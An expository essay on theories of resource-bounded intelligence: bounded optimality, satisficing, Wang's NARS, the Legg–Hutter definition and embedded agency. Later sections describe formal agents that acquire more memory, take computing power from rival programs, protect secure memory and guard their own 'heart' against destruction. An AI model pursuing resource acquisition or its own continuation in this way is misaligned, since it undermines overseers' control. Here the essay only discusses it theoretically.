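Their reply is to start with simple machines, where the problem can be solved completely, and to use learning to produce the parts of the program. Suppose a learning algorithm produces one network for each running time, and each network comes within 0.01 of the best accuracy possible at that running time. If the estimates of the networks' accuracy are also off by at most 0.01, the sequence built from them is within 0.03 of the best possible value. The researchers prove that, in general, the loss is at most the error in the networks plus twice the error in the estimates, with a probability that rises with the amount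 of training data. The theorem relies on the sorter's very simple structure, in which a program is just a list of networks.

Finding a good program can be harder than solving the problem it is meant for. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* makes this objection to theories that say evolution has already found an efficient design for the mind. It models evolution's task as an adaptation problem and proves that the versions of this problem that the theories depend on are intractable. Evolution could easily find the classical rational agent, but that agent could not compute its choices in time.

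A proof of this kind concerns the general problem, so particular cases may still be easy, as the mail sorter is. Evolution also doesn't have to find the best design for its products to work well. But if we claim only that a program is good, rather than optimal, we can no longer use bounded optimality to predict exactly what it will do.

### Changing the machine or the environment

The best program also depends on details that may change. If the next letter could arrive at any moment within 20 seconds instead of 10, the best program in the example changes from quick then medium, which reads 40% of letters correctly, to quick then slow, which reads 49%. A faster computer can also change which program is best. A result about one sorter is therefore of little use for understanding the next, and of no use for understanding intelligence in general.

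Russell and Subramanian accept that the best program depends on the machine, and hope that the asymptotic version will reduce this dependence. They speculate that the best designs will be fairly stable as long as the computer is neither so small that every change matters nor so powerful that it can compute perfect decisions. They also note that game theory already has results about specific machines, such as Neyman's theorem on cooperation between players with limited memory.

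The dependence on the environment is harder to deal with. The mail sorter's letters come from a fixed probability distribution, and each letter is a separate problem. An agent that learns may change what it will face later, for instance by taking on harder tasks as it improves. The paper keeps the learning algorithm outside the agent, and says that an agent containing its own may have no stable best configuration if its program is too small. Such an agent would have to plan for a shorter period and rewrite itself as its program became obsolete.

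### Programs that manage nothing

The mail sorter's best program makes no decisions about time. With a known deadline or a fixed penalty per second, it runs one network. With an uncertain deadline, it runs a list of networks in a fixed order and stops when a letter arrives. The designer used the table of values to compare the alternatives beforehand, and the computer in the post office has no access to that table. Under the distinction between spending time and managing it, this program only spends time, even though no program sorts better on the same machine.

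Russell and Subramanian do not regard this as a defect. They judge an agent by what it does, and do not assume that it must reason about its own computations, or even reason at all. They agree with the philosopher Daniel Dennett that the best procedure may be neither elegant nor illuminating. Dennett's example was a philosophy department choosing its PhD students. Leaving the comparison to the designer is also one way to avoid the regress in which deciding how to compute takes further computing.

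A program that manages its own time can still be the best one if managing improves its results more than the time spent on it worsens them. Suppose the next letter is equally likely to come after 3 or 7.5 seconds, and the computer can check a sensor to find out which. Without the sensor, the best programs read 35% of letters correctly. One runs the slow network alone, and the other runs the quick network and then the medium one. With the sensor, the computer can run the quick network when it has 3 seconds and the slow one when it has 7.5, and read 45% correctly. But the slow network needs 7 of the 7.5 seconds, so if checking the sensor takes more than half a second, the slow network can't finish in time and the computer can again read at most 35% correctly.

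Bounded optimality therefore determines whether a given machine should manage its time in a given environment, provided that someone can compare the programs. It does not explain how a machine could manage its time in an environment the designer did not foresee. The definition averages over environments that the designer has listed and assigned probabilities to, and a program that is best on that average may do very badly in an environment that is not on the list.

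### Resource-rational analysis

Cognitive scientists have applied the same idea to people. In resource-rational analysis, which Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths developed, the human brain takes the place of the machine M, and the heuristics it can carry out take the place of the programs. The researcher works out which heuristic best balances good results against the time and effort it uses, then checks whether people behave that way. An essay on Edge, a website where scientists write for general readers, argues that when people depart from classical rationality, researchers may be comparing them to the wrong standard.

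Unlike the designer of a mail sorter, a psychologist doesn't know the machine's specification. Russell remarks that one can show that human mistakes are the product of a well-designed program "if you make enough assumptions". A researcher who can adjust the brain's supposed limits until the predictions fit can explain too much, as Halpern and Pass can with their adjustable costs. The assumed limits therefore need evidence other than the behaviour they are supposed to explain.

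Studies of how people divide their time provide some evidence for bounded optimality. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, from October 2025, used a chess engine and a large collection of online games to estimate how much players gained by thinking. It found that the time players spent on a move reflected both the benefit of thinking and the disadvantage of using up the clock, and that the link between time and benefit varied with expertise. This is good evidence that people manage their thinking time sensibly, but weaker evidence for bounded optimality, since many programs other than the best one would also spend longer on the moves where thinking helps most.

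*Decision, Inference, and Information*, a December 2025 paper mainly about another theory of the mind, says research in cognitive science increasingly supports the view that intelligent behaviour maximises utility under resource constraints. Researchers also continue to find new uses for this approach. Bai, Jin and colleagues (2026) apply a version with several levels to the way people read, in *Hierarchical resource rationality explains human reading behaviour*. Successful predictions would not answer the intractability proof, however, because the proof concerns how the brain could have acquired such a good program, and the experiments only test whether people behave as if it has one.

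## The view that scarcity of resources is part of what intelligence is

Russell and Subramanian define the best program for a given machine, and their definition also applies to machines with more than enough time and memory. Other theorists hold that intelligence is what a system needs when it lacks the time and knowledge to work out the right answer, so they think any definition of intelligence must include that shortage.

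### Simon's aspiration levels

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, held an earlier form of this view. He thought people often cannot find the best option, because the calculation is too long or they lack information. Instead, they set an aspiration level and take the first option that reaches it. If no option reaches it after a while, they lower it. In 1956 Simon named this satisficing, a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice".

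Suppose someone is looking for a flat. Each flat is equally likely to score anything from 0 to 100, and each viewing takes 2 points of effort.

| Aspiration level | Average number of viewings | Average score of the chosen flat | Score minus effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 75 | 71 |
| 80 | 5 | 90 | 80 |
| 95 | 20 | 97.5 | 57.5 |

The best level is 80. For someone who has found a flat that scores exactly 80, one more viewing improves the score by 2 points on average, which equals the 2 points deducted for the viewing. Satisficing at this level gives the same result as weighing the expected improvement from each viewing against the deduction.

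But to work out the 80, the flat hunter has to know the range of scores and how common each one is. Simon was interested in people who don't know this and have to guess a level and adjust it. Used-car dealers seem to work this way. In an analysis of 628 dealers, 97% relied on some form of satisficing. Most started with a price in the middle of the range for comparable cars and lowered it by about 3% if the car hadn't sold after 24 days. Two nearly identical cars can therefore have different prices at the same dealership if one arrived earlier.

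In his Nobel Prize speech, Simon said that decision makers can look for the best solution in a simplified world (optimising) or a satisfactory one in a more realistic world (satisficing), and that neither approach is better in general. Wang makes the stronger claim that intelligence consists of working under a shortage of resources.

### Insufficient knowledge and resources

Wang (2019), in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". To adapt, in his sense, is to learn from experience on the assumption that the future will resemble the past. Wang, in *Computation and Intelligence in Problem Solving*, breaks the rest of the definition into three conditions:

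- **Finite:** the system has a constant capacity for processing information.
- **Real-time:** every task comes with a time requirement, and new tasks can arrive while the system is busy.
- **Open:** the system accepts any knowledge and any question that its language can express.

A chess program playing under a tournament clock is finite and has to work in real time, but it isn't open, because it can't be given problems outside chess. Its designer knows in advance what kind of problem it will face and can make sure it has enough memory.

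A system that meets all three conditions has no such protection. New knowledge may contradict what it already believes. Some questions will go beyond what it knows, so it has to guess and be ready to revise the guess. It usually can't consult everything relevant before an answer is due, and it can't keep everything it learns. Researchers often deal with these difficulties separately and hope to combine the solutions later. In *Intelligence under restriction*, Wang argues against this approach because he sees the difficulties as aspects of a single problem.

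### How NARS divides its time

Wang designed a program, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS), around the three conditions. It runs on an ordinary computer. Users give it statements, such as "a dove is a kind of bird", and questions, all in a formal language. NARS combines statements to draw conclusions and answer the questions.

No belief in NARS is certain, since contrary evidence can always turn up. *Case-by-Case Problem Solving* (Wang, 2008) gives each belief two numbers. Its frequency is the share of the evidence that supports it, and its confidence is n/(n + 1), where n is the amount of evidence. A statement that was true in three of four tests has a frequency of 0.75 and a confidence of 0.80. If it fails a fifth test, its frequency falls to 0.60 but its confidence rises to about 0.83.

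NARS treats every question as a task, and every new piece of knowledge as well, because it has to work out the consequences. It usually has more tasks than it can finish, so it gives each one a priority above 0 and no higher than 1, and divides its time in proportion. A task with a priority of 0.8 gets twice as much time as one with 0.4. If the task with 0.4 is the only one, it gets all the time.

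With fixed priorities, a task that arrived early would end up with more time than an equally important one that arrived late. To prevent this, NARS lets priorities decay. Each task has a durability, d, which is between 0 and 1. After one unit of time, the priority falls from u to u · d, and after t units it is u · d^t. Adding up the priority over all future time gives the task's expected total:

T = ∫ u · d^t dt = −u / ln d

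where t runs from 0 to infinity and a constant that sets the unit of time is left out.

An urgent task that soon stops mattering might start with u = 0.8 and d = 0.5. Its total is 0.8/0.693, or about 1.15. A less urgent but more durable task, with u = 0.4 and d = 0.9, has a total of 0.4/0.105, or about 3.80.

| Time | Priority of urgent task | Priority of durable task | Urgent task's share of the time the two receive |
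|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 67% |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 53% |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 38% |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.26 | 16% |
| 8 | 0.003 | 0.17 | 2% |

The urgent task goes faster at first, but after about 1.2 units of time the durable one overtakes it. In the end, the durable task receives more than three times as much attention.

Wang stresses that these quantities are relative, and the formula predicts actual running time only under some assumptions. If NARS takes 10,000 steps per unit of time and has many other tasks, with all the priorities always adding up to about 40, the urgent task gets about 290 steps and the durable one about 950. If the two tasks were alone in the system, they would share all 10,000 steps in every unit, and the urgent task would get about 18,700 in total before its share dwindled to nothing. The formula also assumes that the numbers stay fixed, but in practice NARS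 revises them after every step it spends on a task.

NARS can answer a question before it has finished working on it. It reports the best answer it has found, lowers the question's priority, and reports again if it finds a better one. A user may get several answers to one question, or none if NARS spends its time on other tasks early on.

### The bag and the inference cycle

Memory is scarce as well, and NARS manages it with a structure Wang calls a bag. A bag holds up to a fixed number of items, each with a priority. NARS draws items from it at random, with probability proportional to their priority. When a new item arrives at a full bag, NARS drops the item with the lowest priority.

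If a NARS bag has room for three items and holds items with priorities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the system draws them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. If an item with a priority of 0.2 arrives, it replaces the 0.1 item, and the chances become about 55%, 27% and 18%. In Wang's description, the system removes the old item before adding the new one, so even a new item with a priority of 0.05 would replace the 0.1 item.

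The same structure appears at two levels. NARS groups everything that mentions a given term into what Wang calls a concept, so there is a concept for "dove" and another for "bird". The memory as a whole is a bag of concepts, and each concept contains a bag of tasks and a bag of beliefs. This keeps the search short, because the inference rules only combine sentences that share a term. The system then repeats the following cycle:

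1. Move newly arrived tasks into the concepts they mention.
2. Draw a concept.
3. Draw a task and a belief from that concept.
4. Apply the inference rules that fit the pair.
5. Adjust the priority and durability of the concept, the task and the belief according to how good the result was, and put all three back.
6. Treat the results as new tasks, and report any that is the best answer so far to a user's question.

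Suppose NARS has two beliefs, that a dove is a kind of bird and that a bird is a kind of animal, and a user asks whether a dove is a kind of animal. In one cycle, NARS might draw the concept "dove", the question, and the first belief. From these it derives a new question, whether a bird is an animal. That question goes to the concept "bird", where a later cycle may match it with the second belief. NARS can then combine the two beliefs, report that a dove is an animal, and raise the priority of the beliefs that helped. If the concept "dove" contains many higher-priority beliefs, this could take much longer or never happen.

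A derived question competes for time separately from the question that led to it, and can outlast it. The extra work may help with a similar question later, which matters because Wang wants NARS to adapt. It would be wasteful if NARS existed only to answer its users.

According to Wang, each cycle takes roughly the same time however large the bags are. The path to an answer is less predictable, and NARS may treat the same question briefly when it is busy and thoroughly when it is idle. Wang argues that problem solving of this kind is not computation, though each cycle is. In *Solving a Problem With or Without a Program*, Wang (2013) concludes that such a system can sometimes solve a problem without being given a program for problems of that type.

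NARS also divides its time differently from Dean and Boddy's schedulers, which plan ahead using performance profiles. Wang objects that a plan made beforehand will be badly wrong if most of the information about a task appears only while the system is working on it. He prefers to start many tasks and shift time towards the promising ones. He compares this to the "parallel terraced scan" of Douglas Hofstadter's research group, in which a program explores many paths at once, moving faster along those that look better while still learning about the others.

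The disadvantage of NARS is that it never estimates the value of another step on a task. Its priorities reflect how useful an item has been and how relevant it is now. Nobody has to specify a utility function, but without one there is no standard, like Russell and Subramanian's, for judging one division of time better than another.

### Two kinds of forgetting

Wang distinguishes relative from absolute forgetting. In relative forgetting, an item is still in memory, but time is short and its priority is so low that NARS rarely draws it. If its priority is 0.01 and the priorities in the bag add up to 50, NARS draws it about once in 5,000 draws. Absolute forgetting happens when a bag runs out of space and NARS removes an item from it permanently.

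Many programs free memory once they no longer need its contents, but NARS has to delete things that might still be useful. On an ordinary computer with a full disk, the owner makes that choice. NARS will sometimes delete the wrong thing. Wang calls many such mistakes rational, given the conditions the system works under, and says the only way to prevent them is to restrict the problems it may face. He also points out that remembering everything equally well would not help, because every item would then be equally hard to find.

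### How much evidence there is for NARS

Wang makes some claims that are easy to test, such as that NARS usually answers a question sooner the second time, and that its performance declines gradually as problems get harder and its stock of knowledge grows. In *Computation and Intelligence in Problem Solving*, he derives these properties from the system's design but gives no running times, success rates or comparisons with other programs. In *Case-by-Case Problem Solving*, he refers readers to working examples on the project's website, where NARS makes plans, learns skills and chooses between alternatives.

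Such examples are evidence that the three conditions can be built into a working program. They are weak evidence that the program works well, and even weaker evidence that it does so because of the priorities. To test the priorities, one could run the same inference rules on the same stream of questions, once with Wang's priorities and once with every item equally likely to be drawn, and count the useful answers that arrive in time. Some properties can be shown without an experiment. For example, a hard question can't paralyse NARS because the question's priority decays, but a program that gave up on every question after a minute would have that property too.

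When people know an algorithm for a problem and have the resources to run it, Wang recommends using it instead of NARS, since it will be more reliable and efficient.

### The dispute with Legg and Hutter

Legg and Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and the intelligence score they base on this definition leaves out computing time and memory. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they discuss several definitions that do include limits, including Wang's and one by Simon and his colleague Allen Newell, who wrote of appropriate behaviour "within some limits of speed and complexity". Legg and Hutter consider adding such limits "either superfluous, or wrong".

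They argue that mentioning limited resources in the definition is superfluous if the limits are unavoidable, because every agent then has them anyway. If the limits are avoidable, someone might discover a vastly more powerful kind of computing, and it would be odd to say that the resulting machines were not intelligent. They add that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we would not call the rat more intelligent just because its brain is smaller. They want researchers to look for algorithms that achieve the most intelligence per unit of computation, but they treat this as a goal of AI research, not part of the definition.

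It is fair to call the resource condition superfluous in a definition that says only "limited". Wang's condition, "insufficient", is stronger. A pocket calculator has limited memory, but it has enough for every sum its keys can enter, so Wang's definition excludes it and the word "limited" would not. Xu (2024), in *What is Meant by AGI?*, defines general intelligence as adaptation to open environments "using limited resources". The resource condition in that definition depends mostly on the word "open", because the unrestricted supply of new problems makes limited resources run short.

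Wang defines intelligence as the ability to adapt when short of resources, which both the rat and the human have. The rat is a good objection to measuring intelligence per gram of brain, but Wang's definition doesn't do this.

The vastly more powerful machine is a better objection, but it works only if the machine's power is unlimited. A chess position has about 30 legal moves, so a computer a billion times faster can search only about six moves further ahead. If the machine accepts any question, it will still get many that it can't finish answering, so Wang can call it intelligent. His definition excludes only a machine that never runs short of anything, such as AIXI. I think most people would side with Legg and Hutter on that case, since it sounds strange to call a machine unintelligent because it always succeeds.

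Wang can partly answer this objection, because he requires only that an intelligent system *be able* to work with scarce resources. A copy of NARS given unlimited memory would still have that ability, which AIXI lacks.

Legg and Hutter come close to Wang's position when they remark that solving a problem in the very long run might take little intelligence, since trying a vast number of solutions could eventually work. But under their measure, an agent does not lower its score by trying the same vast number of solutions internally between actions.

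Wang's main reply, in *Intelligence under restriction*, is that systems with limited and unlimited resources have "fundamentally different properties", whichever we call intelligent. He adds that a limited system need not approach an unlimited one as its resources grow. For example, NARS forgets things and gives provisional answers, while AIXI has no reason to do either. This is a good argument for a separate theory of resource-limited systems, but it doesn't settle which systems we should call intelligent, as Wang effectively concedes.

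Wang's *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* judges working definitions by four criteria taken from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap: closeness to common usage, exactness, fruitfulness for research and simplicity. Wang admits that the criteria can conflict and that researchers weigh them differently. Legg and Hutter's definition is more exact because it is a formula, although nobody can compute it. Common usage supports Wang's definition on sorting programs, which few people call intelligent, and Legg and Hutter's on the machine that always succeeds. Fruitfulness depends largely on what systems like NARS achieve, and Wang lacks the measurements needed to show that.

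*Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2020) makes a milder criticism. It accepts much of Wang's definition but suggests that success at tasks should count for slightly more, as it does when people call an animal or a human expert intelligent. A system could adapt as well as its experience allowed and still be bad at everything it tried.

### Storing results and summarising them

A Turing machine that has just solved a problem takes exactly as long to solve it again from the same starting tape. NARS keeps its conclusions, so it can often reuse them. Some theorists have recently argued that any intelligent system must also store what it has solved, because its time is finite and it can't work everything out afresh. Its memory is finite too, so it can't store every case and must form abstractions that cover many cases at once.

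Nobody has proved this view in its general form. Its defenders offer formal results about related matters, such as the difficulty of recognising whether a situation is new, but they list as an open problem how much time a given amount of stored knowledge saves.

Finite time gives an agent a reason to store answers only if problems can recur. Suppose solving a problem takes 10 seconds, and storing the answer and retrieving it take half a second each. If the problem recurs once, storing the answer reduces the total time from 20 seconds to 11. If it never recurs, storing wastes half a second. With at most one recurrence, storing saves time on average only if the chance of that recurrence is above about 5%. If memory is scarcer than time, an agent can do better by discarding results and recomputing them, as Williams's simulation does.

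*What should we forget?* (2025) argues that storage becomes necessary when the world changes and a system cannot later recover what it failed to record. Storing a value that the system could recompute, which programmers call memoization, only saves time. For example, a weather station can recalculate last year's average temperature at any time, but only if it kept the readings.

Part of the step from finite memory to abstraction is easy to prove. A three-bit memory has eight possible states, so if an agent has had one of nine different histories, at least two of them must leave its memory in the same state, and the agent can't tell those two apart from then on. But losing a distinction is not the same as forming a useful abstraction. A security camera that records over its oldest footage also works within a finite memory, but it extracts nothing general from what it deletes.

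*Graceful forgetting* (2025) describes a better way to lose detail, with a model of memory that constantly replaces records, old and new, with more compact statistical summaries. The two numbers that NARS attaches to a belief work in much the same way. One can work out from a frequency of 0.75 and a confidence of 0.80 that three of four tests succeeded, but not which one failed.

Summaries of this kind cannot always replace the data. *What should we forget?* cites a result in learning theory that some classes of concepts cannot be learned with bounded memory, however many examples the learner sees.

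## The view that an agent's computation is part of the world it acts in

In most of the models so far, the agent's computer is outside the world in which the agent acts, and only observations and actions pass between them. But someone can unplug a real computer, edit its files or install a faster processor. Some theorists therefore treat the agent's memory and computation as parts of the environment, subject to the same laws as everything else in it.

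### What an agent outside its world cannot represent

Demski and Garrabrant's series of posts *Embedded Agency* compares an agent like AIXI to someone playing a video game. The player sees the screen and presses buttons, but nothing in the game can change the player's brain. Likewise, AIXI's definition includes no event that could alter its record of past observations. AIXI's environment also waits while AIXI thinks. In Russell and Subramanian's model, the environment keeps going while the program computes, but nothing the program does can change the machine it runs on.

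Suppose the agent with the full disk can order a second disk. An ordinary model can represent the order as an action and the delivery as an observation, but it can't represent the main benefit, that the agent will remember more afterwards and so make better choices. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) explains that the agent values an action by looking ahead with its present model of the world, and this calculation leaves out the more accurate model it would have with a better computer. The agent can't simulate the better computer either, because the world would change before the slow simulation finished.

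The difficulty comes from the limits on an agent's resources. Hibbard proves that an agent with unlimited resources never chooses to change its own program, provided the environment can affect the agent only through observations and the agent changes its program only for a strict improvement.

Agents can also compete for computing power. Hibbard ran experiments in which two programs repeatedly played matching pennies, a game where one player wins if both coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. Each program used a lookup table to learn patterns in its opponent's moves, and winning enlarged a program's table while shrinking its opponent's. Over a wide range of settings, one program eventually held all the memory and the other could never recover. The contest became stable when the programs made more random moves. The outcome depends on Hibbard's rule that winning brings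 memory, but a model with fixed machines couldn't include such a rule.

### A program that writes its own successor

*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) moves the agent into its environment in three stages, starting with an agent that is still outside. In each turn, the agent's program may run for at most t̃ steps and use at most l̃ bits for its code and working memory combined. The program receives only the latest observation, and it outputs an action and the complete program for the next turn. If it doesn't finish in time, the machine uses default values.

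An agent of this kind can remember something only by writing it into its successor. To remember that a light was red five turns ago, the agent needs every program since then to have passed that fact on, and the bits that store it cannot be used for anything else. The agent therefore chooses what to remember when it chooses a successor.

The best first program is the one with the highest expected utility over all computable environments, some weighted more than others. This in effect combines bounded optimality with Legg and Hutter's intelligence score. No algorithm can calculate which program is best, but a computer can run that program because it must stay within the limits t̃ and l̃. As in AIXItl, the designer sets these limits and the agent cannot change them.

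### An environment that can edit the agent

In the next step, the environment gets access to the agent's code and memory. The agent now only proposes its successor, and the environment returns the program that will run. This may be the proposed program, a damaged copy, or an improved version installed by an engineer. The agent can try to predict such changes. According to Orseau and Ring, AIXI and the Gödel machine cannot, even in principle, although someone could give a Gödel machine a special procedure for accepting outside code that comes with a proof that it is better.

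Observations no longer need a separate channel. When a camera detects a red light, the environment changes some bits in the agent's memory. At this stage, though, computation is again unlimited, because a device outside the world runs the agent's program and returns the result instantly.

An environment that can read an agent's code can also penalize the agent for that code. Orseau and Ring point out that for every agent, there is an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. So no agent does as well as every other in all such environments, even in the long run. Hutter's pair of environments already showed that no agent can do well everywhere, but in his example the agent loses reward by choosing the wrong action. In Orseau and Ring's, an agent could get less reward than a program that behaves identically and differs only by one redundant instruction.

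An agent can still be best on average. An environment that singles out one program has to contain enough information to identify it. If the program is 1,000 bits long and has no shorter description, the environment needs about 1,000 bits too. If each extra bit halves an environment's weight in the average, this one gets only about 2^−1000 of the total.

*Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses a related idea to score an agent's intelligence. The score is the agent's average reward over environments that take the agent itself as an input, along with the history so far. Such an environment could run the agent on a history that never happened and reward it according to what it would have done.

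In a companion paper, Orseau and Ring examine a further problem that arises when the environment can access an agent's memory. Hibbard reports their conclusion that an agent can't always tell whether the environment has altered its memory. Orseau and Ring also construct an environment of this kind in which every deterministic agent always gets 0, while an agent that picks among four actions at random averages 0.25. Hibbard suggests that an agent with a small amount of secure memory could store the keys for authentication codes there, and the codes would reveal changes to the rest of its memory. The agent would then have a reason to protect the secure part.

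### An agent that the world computes

The last step removes the outside computer, so the environment runs the agent's program along with everything else. Orseau and Ring describe a Turing machine that holds the agent on one of its several tapes and uses that tape like any other working tape.

The value of a history is then

V(π_<t) = Σ ρ(π_t | π_<t) · [γ_t · u(π_1:t) + V(π_1:t)]

and the best initial program is

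π* = arg max V(π_1), over all π_1 of at most l̃ bits

The symbols have the following meanings:

- π_t is the content of the agent's part of the world at time t, including its code and memory. The sum runs over everything this content could be.
- π_<t is the sequence of contents before time t, and π_1:t is the sequence up to and including time t.
- ρ(π_t | π_<t) is the probability that the world produces π_t after that sequence.
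- u(π_1:t) is the utility of the sequence so far, a number from 0 to 1.
- γ_t is the weight of time t. The weights add up to 1, so the total stays finite.
- V(π_1:t) is the value of everything that comes later.
- l̃ is the maximum length of the initial program.

The equation contains no actions, observations or time limit t̃. The first model needed t̃ to limit how long the environment paused for the agent at each turn. In this model, the world and the agent's program advance together. A program that needs a million steps to reach a decision completes them only if nothing in the world stops it first, and ρ already accounts for this.

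The length limit is still needed because someone outside the environment chooses the initial program before the environment can restrict it. If nothing is known about the environment, the best program might be infinitely long, for instance because it contains a prepared response to every possible situation. Orseau and Ring interpret the limit, l̃, as the number of bits that programmers are willing to use. It applies only at the start, and afterwards the agent can grow as far as the environment allows. Hibbard notes that a finite environment would make the limit unnecessary.

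### Keeping the heart intact

Orseau and Ring illustrate the equation with Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton, which is a grid of cells that all follow the same rule. Each cell is either live or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell becomes live if exactly three are. This rule is enough for the grid to carry out any computation that a Turing machine can.

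The agent starts as a square of cells. If l̃ is 10,000 bits, the square is 100 cells wide. One small pattern inside it is the agent's "heart". Utility is 1 as long as the heart keeps its pattern and 0 otherwise. Outside the square, the cells can be in any state, and some may send out gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid and can destroy the heart.

Suppose the next 100 steps each have a weight of 1/100, and a destroyed heart never comes back. If an unprotected heart has a 10% chance of destruction at each step, its expected value is 0.09. If a guard around it reduces the chance to 2%, the value rises to 0.425. A guard that takes 12,000 cells wouldn't fit into the initial square, but a smaller program might be able to build the guard from surrounding cells once the world is running.

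The same example shows how the world limits the time for thinking. A glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps. If the agent detects one when it is 10 cells from the heart, it has 40 steps to respond, so a calculation that takes 60 steps finishes too late. This limit follows from the glider's speed and distance, without anyone having to set it.

The heart may drift away from its original cells, and the boundary between the agent and its surroundings may soon disappear. After the start, π_t is only a window on the part of the world that determines the utility. This window could even cover the whole grid, for example if the aim were to have as many live cells as possible. As with bounded optimality, the agent need not represent this aim.

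Computing also takes energy. In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. Erasing all 2^37 bits of the laptop's memory would release at least 4 × 10^−10 joules, far too little to explain why laptops get hot. The minimum applies to slow erasure. Erasing faster releases more heat, so a device can save time by using more energy. A computer can avoid some erasures by running its steps backwards to clear its working memory, but an agent that keeps recording new observations has to erase something once its memory is full. Orseau and Ring's equation needs no extra term for any of this, because ρ includes the laws of physics.

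### An agent smaller than its world

An agent inside the world is smaller than the world, so it can't hold a complete copy of it. Suppose a world consists only of the laptop with its 2^37 bits of memory and a light switch. A full record of this world takes 2^37 + 1 bits, one more than the laptop has. The record would also have to include itself.

A commenter under *Embedded Agency* objected that a part can sometimes encode the whole. Many fractals, for example, contain exact smaller copies of themselves. Another commenter replied that this works only for infinite sets, where a part can have as many elements as the whole. For instance, doubling pairs every whole number with a different even number, even though the even numbers are only some of the whole numbers. The pairing fails for the numbers from 1 to 10 because only five of them are even, and a real computer's memory is also finite.

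The world might still have a short description. Demski and Garrabrant accept that a small agent could know the true laws of physics and the initial conditions but be able to predict the consequences only very roughly. The rule of the Game of Life fits in two sentences, but someone who knows it and the starting pattern may have no idea whether the heart will survive a million steps. Probability theory offers little help, because it normally assumes that an agent knows everything that follows from its beliefs.

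If the agent uses simplified models instead, the truth may not be among them, and learning can go badly wrong. Suppose an agent considers only two hypotheses about a fair coin, that it lands heads 40% of the time or 60% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 60% by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. A lead of ten heads makes the agent about 98% sure of the 60% hypothesis, and a lead of ten tails makes it equally sure of the 40% hypothesis. With a fair coin, both leads keep recurring, so the agent's opinion swings back and forth forever.

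The agent's model is also part of the world it describes. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a map of an unfinished road. If the builders see the map and deliberately build the road somewhere else, no map can be right. One mathematical solution, used in reflective AIXI, is a reflective oracle, a device that answers questions about machines that can consult the same device. The oracle answers at random when a definite answer would contradict itself.

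### Formal work from 2025

The simplest way to bring AIXI into its world is to let it predict its own actions as it predicts its observations. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* analyses such an agent, called joint AIXI. In one test, the environment returns each action, 0 or 1, as the reward. People would notice this almost immediately, but for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's model never becomes reliably certain of it. No computer can generate these sequences, and joint AIXI itself might never produce one. If the model's probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, it does learn every deterministic environment. Nobody knows whether this also holds for environments with randomness.

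*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses a similar kind of self-prediction for agents that meet each other. Suppose two identical copies of a program play the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs from Halpern and Pass's version. A copy that treats its own choice as evidence of what the other will do expects 3 from cooperating and −3 from defecting, so it cooperates. The paper proves that its agents can predict one another consistently without endlessly reasoning about what each thinks the other thinks. More of this reasoning would add computation but no new information, and the agents already have all the computation they need.

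These agents are part of the world they predict, but no computer can run them. They all have to consult the same oracle, whose answers are fixed in advance so that the predictions agree. According to the paper, any practical approximation is likely to lose the guarantee that the true universe is among the agent's hypotheses.

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) keeps the agent limited by modeling it as a finite region of a world that can carry out any computation. Every cell in this world follows the same local rule, as in the Game of Life. The size of the region's internal state limits what the agent can do, so the designer doesn't have to add a limit. A larger agent can do more, but it is still smaller than the world.

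They propose a goal for such an agent, which they call interactivity:

I = K(future) − K(future | past)

Here K(future) is the length of the shortest program that produces the agent's future observations and actions, and K(future | past) is the length when that program can also read the past ones. An agent that always does the same thing scores close to 0, because a short program can produce its future without reading its past. An agent that acts at random also scores close to 0, because reading its past doesn't make the program much shorter. An agent that keeps repeating a random block of 1,000 bits scores about 1,000, but it has to store the block somewhere.

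Calculating interactivity exactly would take more resources than the agent has. Lewandowski and colleagues therefore estimate it as the difference in error between two predictors of the agent's behaviour, one that keeps learning and one that has stopped. They prove that an agent that stops learning is not optimal by this measure. This nearly follows from the definition, since the two predictors are then the same and the score is zero. The result doesn't imply that an agent with some other goal should always keep learning.

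In the experiments, the agent observed only its own actions. Deep neural networks with a standard nonlinear function between the layers did not sustain the score, but deep linear networks, which leave that function out, did. Adding layers to the linear networks raised the score a lot, while widening the layers helped only slightly.

### No method for finding the program

Like the definition of bounded optimality, Orseau and Ring's equation gives no way to find the best program. Even comparing two programs requires knowing ρ, and Orseau and Ring admit that "we greatly lack insight" into it. Hibbard adds that the framework gives no way to estimate ρ, because it assumes nothing about what the agent observes. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures* similarly argues that the model seems to capture every problem of being part of the world, but assumes so little that it may not be a useful theory of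 intelligence.

Demski and Garrabrant object that the equation describes a designer of superhuman intelligence who looks at the universe from outside and selects an agent to put into it, but no real agent can step outside the universe. Orseau and Ring partly agree. They write that only the people who write the initial program exercise genuine choice, and that these programmers are also part of the world. But they consider the outside view an advantage because it avoids the puzzles of an agent that reasons about itself. The equation scores each program by what happens to it, and the best program may or may not contain a model of itself.

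That helps with the definition but not with the search. In the discussion of *Embedded World-Models*, a commenter argues that ideal theories often require an agent to compare all practical strategies and follow the best one, but that doing so is not itself a practical strategy. The same problem arises here, because an agent in the world can't carry out the comparison that would have selected it.

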